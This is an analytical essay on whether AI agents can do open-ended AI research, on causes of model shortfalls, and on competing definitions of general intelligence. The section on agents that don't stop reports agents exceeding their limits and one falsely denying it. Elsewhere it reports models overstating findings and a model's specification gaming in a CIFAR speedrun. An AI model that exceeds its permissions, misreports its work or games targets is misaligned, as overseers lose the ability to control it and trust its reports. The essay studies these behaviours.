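A task can be easy to mark and still be very hard if it needs a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to improve on existing ways of training AI, and compared their results with a recent human-invented method that the models hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

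The gain was measurable, so the difficulty can't have been only that nobody could check the answer. But measuring it took expensive experiments, and an agent that can make only a few attempts needs good ideas about what to try. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics, which also require something new, so models can sometimes produce new ideas. In mathematics, though, a model can test many steps by reasoning, without a training run each time.

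METR studied a cheaper version of the problem using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave each of six models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

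To compare these results with human work, METR asked two of the most active volunteers how long their improvements had taken. It estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for a human improvement of about 4%. METR then calculated an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

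METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain, and most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. The agents' ideas were often usable but unoriginal. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project.

Claude Fable, a newer model, showed more originality in a similar contest, which involves training a network to classify small pictures. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. But Fable 5 achieved only 2% of the human gain in Epoch's test, so the same family of models can be inventive on one checkable task and make little progress on another. Each training run in the picture contest is very short,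 which allows far more trial and error and may explain the difference.

These results suggest that a task's length matters less than the time-horizon charts imply. Agents can complete tasks that take people several days when the target is clear and they can easily test their progress. When feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement, agents need a good sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and they have done poorly on such work even when people chose the questions for them.

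### When an agent doesn't stop

Long work also requires knowing when to stop. The small models in Turn Bench stuck to plans that had become pointless, but an agent can also pursue a sensible plan too far. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to exceed their limits. ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied doing so. It also reported that OpenAI thought harmless over-persistence might be the cause but had no satisfying explanation.

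Suppose a manager tells a clerk to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday. Large payments need the manager's approval, but he is away, so the clerk approves them herself in his name. She is exercising agency, because she chooses this as a way to clear the backlog. If she thinks he would agree, she has also misjudged what he asked for, but if she knows he would object, she has understood him and put the deadline ahead of his rules.

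An agent that exceeds its limits to finish a job may have misunderstood its instructions or put the job ahead of the limits. Either way, a purposeful attempt to get round an obstacle is evidence of agency, unlike a loop of repeated text. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by stating the limit explicitly and running the task again. An agent that had misunderstood should stop at the limit, while one that puts the job first might look for another way past it.

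The false denial is some evidence against an innocent misunderstanding, since an agent that believed it had permission would have no obvious reason to hide what it did. But agents also misreport their work when they have broken no rules, so a wrong account need not be a deliberate lie. Epoch's models overstated their results, and TechRadar notes that work at OpenAI that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

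Training may encourage agents to continue when they should stop. If developers reward an agent only for finishing, and the practice tasks rarely include penalties for mistakes, the agent has little opportunity to learn when stopping is better. It may also learn *specification gaming*, meeting the literal terms of a target while defeating its purpose. The post about the picture contest found Claude Fable ahead of other models at both real improvements and specification gaming, so a model that is good at reaching targets evidently doesn't always serve their purpose.

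In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue that current agents may reconsider their latest answer but usually have no component that checks whether the whole job is still going well and steps in when it isn't. They propose tests for this ability, such as giving agents unsolvable tasks to see whether they notice, but haven't yet run them. METR's time horizon can't measure this ability, because its tasks have known solutions and an agent that stops to ask for help fails.

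## Whether the three shortfalls have one cause, and whether intelligence requires closing them

Upreti and colleagues want to add a component to language models that would check whether a whole job is still going well. Developers have already added memory systems, code tools and practice puzzles, and each has raised scores on some tasks. If the shortfalls in data efficiency, completeness and agency have separate causes, developers can address them one at a time. But several prominent researchers trace many of the models' weaknesses to how they learn, and their arguments suggest that all three have a common cause.

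### Starting from the world or from language

Tenenbaum argues that minds begin with the ability to model a changing world, predict what their actions will do, and choose actions that serve their goals. Mice can do this without language or a huge training set, and with brains about a thousandth the size of ours. Children can do it before they speak, and language later lets them use what other people know. LLM developers instead begin with a simple method for finding patterns in data, and hope that world models and reasoning will emerge. Tenenbaum therefore isn't surprised that LLMs have uneven abilities, need carefully chosen training data, and generalise unpredictably. He still thinks scaling is worth betting on for anyone with a trillion dollars.

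*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that English allows "a beautiful five days" but not "a days". *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A flawlessly written letter in which a company asks its supplier to pay a bill the company itself owes would show formal competence without functional competence.

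The distinction comes from research on the brain. The areas that process language respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the next word can produce formal competence without necessarily producing functional competence. The small BabyLM models fit this pattern, since they usually choose the grammatical sentence but do little better than chance on basic world knowledge.

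But how an adult brain divides its work doesn't determine what a machine can learn from text. People write down much of what they know, and the paper accepts that models pick up many non-linguistic abilities from text, though how far that can go is an open question. Functional competence also combines several abilities, which could fail for different reasons. So the distinction is a good argument that fluency doesn't prove thought, but a weaker argument that the three shortfalls have one cause.

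### Learning by experiment

The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasises how children get their data. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He hardly tried to eat it, but banged it, picked it up and turned it over, apparently to find out what a spoon can do to an avocado. She thinks such play is much more systematic than it looks.

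Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, suggest what a child might be looking for. If a learner were rewarded only for new information, it could spend all day watching static on a television, because every moment of static is new. They propose that children seek *empowerment*, which is high when a learner's actions vary and their outcomes vary with them. Its measure is the mutual information between actions $A$ and outcomes $O$:

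$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $H(O \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a toy has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a blue light, and a child presses each half the time. Uncertainty about the colour is one bit, and knowing which button she pressed removes it, so her empowerment is one bit. If the buttons don't affect the static on a television, her empowerment over the static is zero, however much it varies. Her empowerment is also zero if she only ever presses the red button, because then she learns nothing about what else she could do. A learner that seeks empowerment will therefore look for causes it can control, and these will be useful for many later goals.

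Yiu and colleagues describe LLMs' ability to learn about causes as very limited, but they cite studies from 2021 to 2024. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested newer models, and Gopnik was again a co-author. Adults and models had to find out which of four objects turn on a machine, and whether any one of those objects is enough (the OR rule) or all of them must be present (the AND rule). They could test any combination and stop whenever they liked. There are 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, so the learner starts with 32 hypotheses. If a test reduces the number from $N_{t-1}$ to $N_t$, it has provided

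$$\log_2 \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}$$

bits of information. A test that rules out half of them provides one bit, and even perfectly chosen tests can't guarantee an answer in fewer than five.

| Learner | Fully correct, OR rule | Fully correct, AND rule | Tests used when correct, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
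| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 was right more often than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models still lag behind the best human explorers, who needed only 8.5 tests under the AND rule, but this compares the six best adults with all of GPT-5's successful runs. So at least one LLM could design simple experiments about as well as people do, although a task with four objects and two rules is far simpler than what a toddler faces.

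The human results support Gopnik's view that acting matters. Under the AND rule, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. The mismatched results may have confused them, so the first two groups make the better comparison.

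Gopnik regards generative AI as a *cultural technology*, like print or a library, which gives people access to what others have thought. In their Conversations with Tyler interview, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that newer models can prove theorems. Gopnik replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning from text, and that she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions weren't in any existing text. Her challenge about experiments still has some force, because when Epoch AI asked models to invent a better training method, they achieved little of the gain that humans had achieved.

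### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a different explanation in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, but with even more practice.

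This could explain the jagged profile. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects that they often take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. If practice carries over poorly to other tasks, a model will do well mainly on tasks similar to those it trained on. It might then excel at programming contests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

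He also argues that human efficiency comes from a better general method of learning. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which they also learn quickly. The argument isn't conclusive, since people designed programming languages and textbooks to suit human learners, but it would be surprising if that accounted for the whole difference.

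Part of the better method may be a *value function*, an estimate of how well things are going before the result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a model trained only on final results gets no signal until the game ends. Sutskever says a learner could manage without a value function, but more slowly. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. If emotions act as a value function in people, they help with both learning and agency. But the same case shows that a person can lose the ability to make decisions and still be able to solve puzzles.

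### What a common cause predicts

These positions differ, but they can be combined into an argument for a common cause:

1. People learn from few examples, have fairly even abilities and pursue goals because they build models of the world that work in new situations, and act on them.
2. Training on text doesn't reliably produce such models.
3. Extra training, memory and tools improve performance on particular tasks without filling this gap.

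If the premises are true, LLMs will keep falling short in all three respects, and a system that solved the underlying problem should improve in all three together.

The gaps did not close together in 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100%, while models still needed tens of thousands of times more language than a person does. So a system that starts from text can learn to model an unfamiliar environment and act in it, at least when the environment is a small, predictable game. This counts against a strict reading of the second premise.

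A defender can fall back on the third premise. A drug that lowers a patient's fever but not her cough doesn't show that the two have different causes, and practice on games may similarly relieve one symptom without removing the cause. If so, the improvement should be smaller on tasks that developers haven't trained for. Some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 5 improved less on the private Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3, and Qwen's vision model gained far more on BabyVision's puzzles than on most other vision tests. But Opus 5 did improve on the Witness games, so some of what it learned carried over.

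Of the three shortfalls, data efficiency fits the language-first explanation worst. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of alternative approaches, reports that Waymo's driving system, which isn't an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. So a system that learned from roads instead of text also needs far more practice than a teenager. Sutskever's explanation fits this evidence better, because it attributes the shortfall to how systems learn rather than what they learn from.

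Poor memory may be the best candidate for a shared cause. A model that remembers nothing from the day before can't improve at a job without another round of training, scores zero for memory storage, and loses track of long projects. Better memory alone roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But even perfect memory wouldn't reduce the trillions of tokens a model needs in pretraining, so poor memory explains at most part of each shortfall.

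### One addition at a time, or a new start

The practical reply to the common-cause argument is that developers don't need to find the cause. Mahowald and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers had already moved from simply enlarging models to specialised training and external tools. Results since suggest this approach works wherever developers can identify a weakness and train models on it. But it is expensive, because somebody has to build the training tasks, and it does little for situations nobody foresaw.

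Tenenbaum would also combine a language model with other parts, but he would give those parts the central role. In his *model synthesis architecture*, which his group tried out on the canoe races, the language model writes a small program for each situation and the program does the reasoning. He thinks the industry has this backwards, because its systems reason in language and use everything else as a tool. However, his prototype looks much like an LLM with a code tool from the outside.

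Tenenbaum acknowledges a serious limitation, which is that scientists wrote at least part of the program by hand in each area where his group's models predict people's judgements well, whereas nobody programs a child's model of the world. In Chollet's terms, this gives the system a lot of prior knowledge, so the fact that it needs little data is less impressive than it seems. The newer architecture is meant to write its own programs, but so far the group has only a simple prototype.

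Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, wants to replace the language model at the centre of AI systems. His company, AMI Labs, builds on a design called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. JEPA compresses the video into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can ignore the leaves and track a car approaching behind them. LeCun also wants to add a part that acts and learns from the consequences. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it hadn't seen before.

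If this approach works, it would be a good test of the common-cause argument, because the same design is supposed to reduce the need for data and support planning. But moving a few objects with a robot is much simpler than running an accounts department. Sutskever, whose company has raised $3 billion, declined to explain his ideas about human-like learning because of competition. Other researchers are pursuing reinforcement learning with little or no human text. Transformer points out that scaling still works, that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop, and that LLMs may reach human-level AI before the alternatives are ready. The approaches also overlap, since large developers such as Google DeepMind are building world models too.

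### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Some philosophers and scientists think a system can be generally intelligent without closing all these gaps. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current LLMs already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, their standard requires breadth (abilities in many areas) and depth (strong performance in each). It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human would meet that standard.

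They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. In one experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that frontier models have reached the lower two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

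*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their replies to objections. They concede that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They consider autonomy relevant to moral responsibility instead.

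One reader, Will Conner, objected that a *generally* intelligent system may have to form new goals when it meets a new situation, and that the oracle example doesn't settle this. The comment's informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, strengthens his objection. Noticing that a supplier is always paid late and deciding that this is worth looking into seems to be a cognitive task, and an oracle that waits for questions never does it. The four researchers could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but choosing what to work on is a large exception because so much human work begins with it.

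The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the Daily Nous discussion that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test without being intelligent. This shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about actual LLMs, which do well on hidden puzzles whose answers no developer could have listed. Maudlin's other point, which is harder to answer, is that a person's test score is better evidence of her other abilities because we also know that she has a human brain and learned as people do.

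### The chess master and the speed of learning

In the *Nature* comment, the four researchers also argue, on data efficiency, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a single year. Two systems can therefore differ in how efficiently they learn without differing in intelligence.

The two masters are equally good at chess, but they may not be equally intelligent. If a company needed one of them to learn a different game by next month, it would probably choose the one who mastered chess in only a year. The analogy works only if intelligence is the skill someone already has, which Chollet denies.

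Sutskever makes the *Nature* comment's dismissal of this harder to defend. In his interview with Patel, he says that a human being "is not an AGI" in the sense of a finished system that can do everything, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning continually. The four researchers also stress that no individual can do everything. If so, a clerk's intelligence may be general because she could learn to be a nurse or an electrician, which would make the ability to learn central to general intelligence. Sutskever therefore imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

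However, Chollet's standard doesn't automatically exclude LLMs. Frontier models now beat the average person at his grid puzzles, and they look inefficient only if we count the training they had before seeing a puzzle, as his formula does.

### A verdict or a profile

The disagreement is partly about which human qualities the word "intelligence" should cover.

| Standard for general intelligence | Learning from little data | Evenness across abilities | Goals of its own |
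|---|---|---|---|
| The *Nature* comment | No | Partly | No |
| Chollet's definition | Yes | Partly | No |
| The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Conner's suggestion | No | Partly | Yes |

None of these standards requires closing all three shortfalls, so a system could count as generally intelligent under any of them and still differ greatly from a person. Company leaders use other standards. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that the company was 70 to 80% of the way to an AGI that would still be jagged. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

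*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Gary Marcus's newsletter to the *Nature* comment, mainly argues that high test scores don't entail general intelligence. Results in an annual Stanford University report illustrate this. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best model scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for experts, but read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Developers may well have fixed the clock-reading problem by now, but someone choosing a model would still learn more from the two scores than from their average or the label "AGI".

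Gopnik's deeper reason for preferring a profile is that she doubts general intelligence is one thing, because some abilities work against each other. Exploring widely helps a child discover something unexpected, while staying focused helps her finish her homework. Someone can be better than average at both and still be unable to do both at once, so this is consistent with the finding that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at others. Because of this trade-off, the best balance depends on the task, and no single ranking of minds will suit every purpose.

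A profile based on human faculties can also miss a difference that matters a lot for current AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Both kinds of task involve reasoning and planning, so a good score for either faculty may come entirely from tasks that a program can mark. Kapoor et al. expect AI to keep improving quickly, and criticise most tests of whether AI can automate AI research for measuring only performance on easily verifiable tasks.

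Their main evidence for the chasm is the July study in which experts rejected two research papers by AI agents. Two papers judged at one time can show a gap, but not that it is growing. Naam provides better evidence of growth. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. Real work differs from benchmarks in more than open-endedness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open-endedness. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models and better harnesses, which would measure changes in the gap directly.
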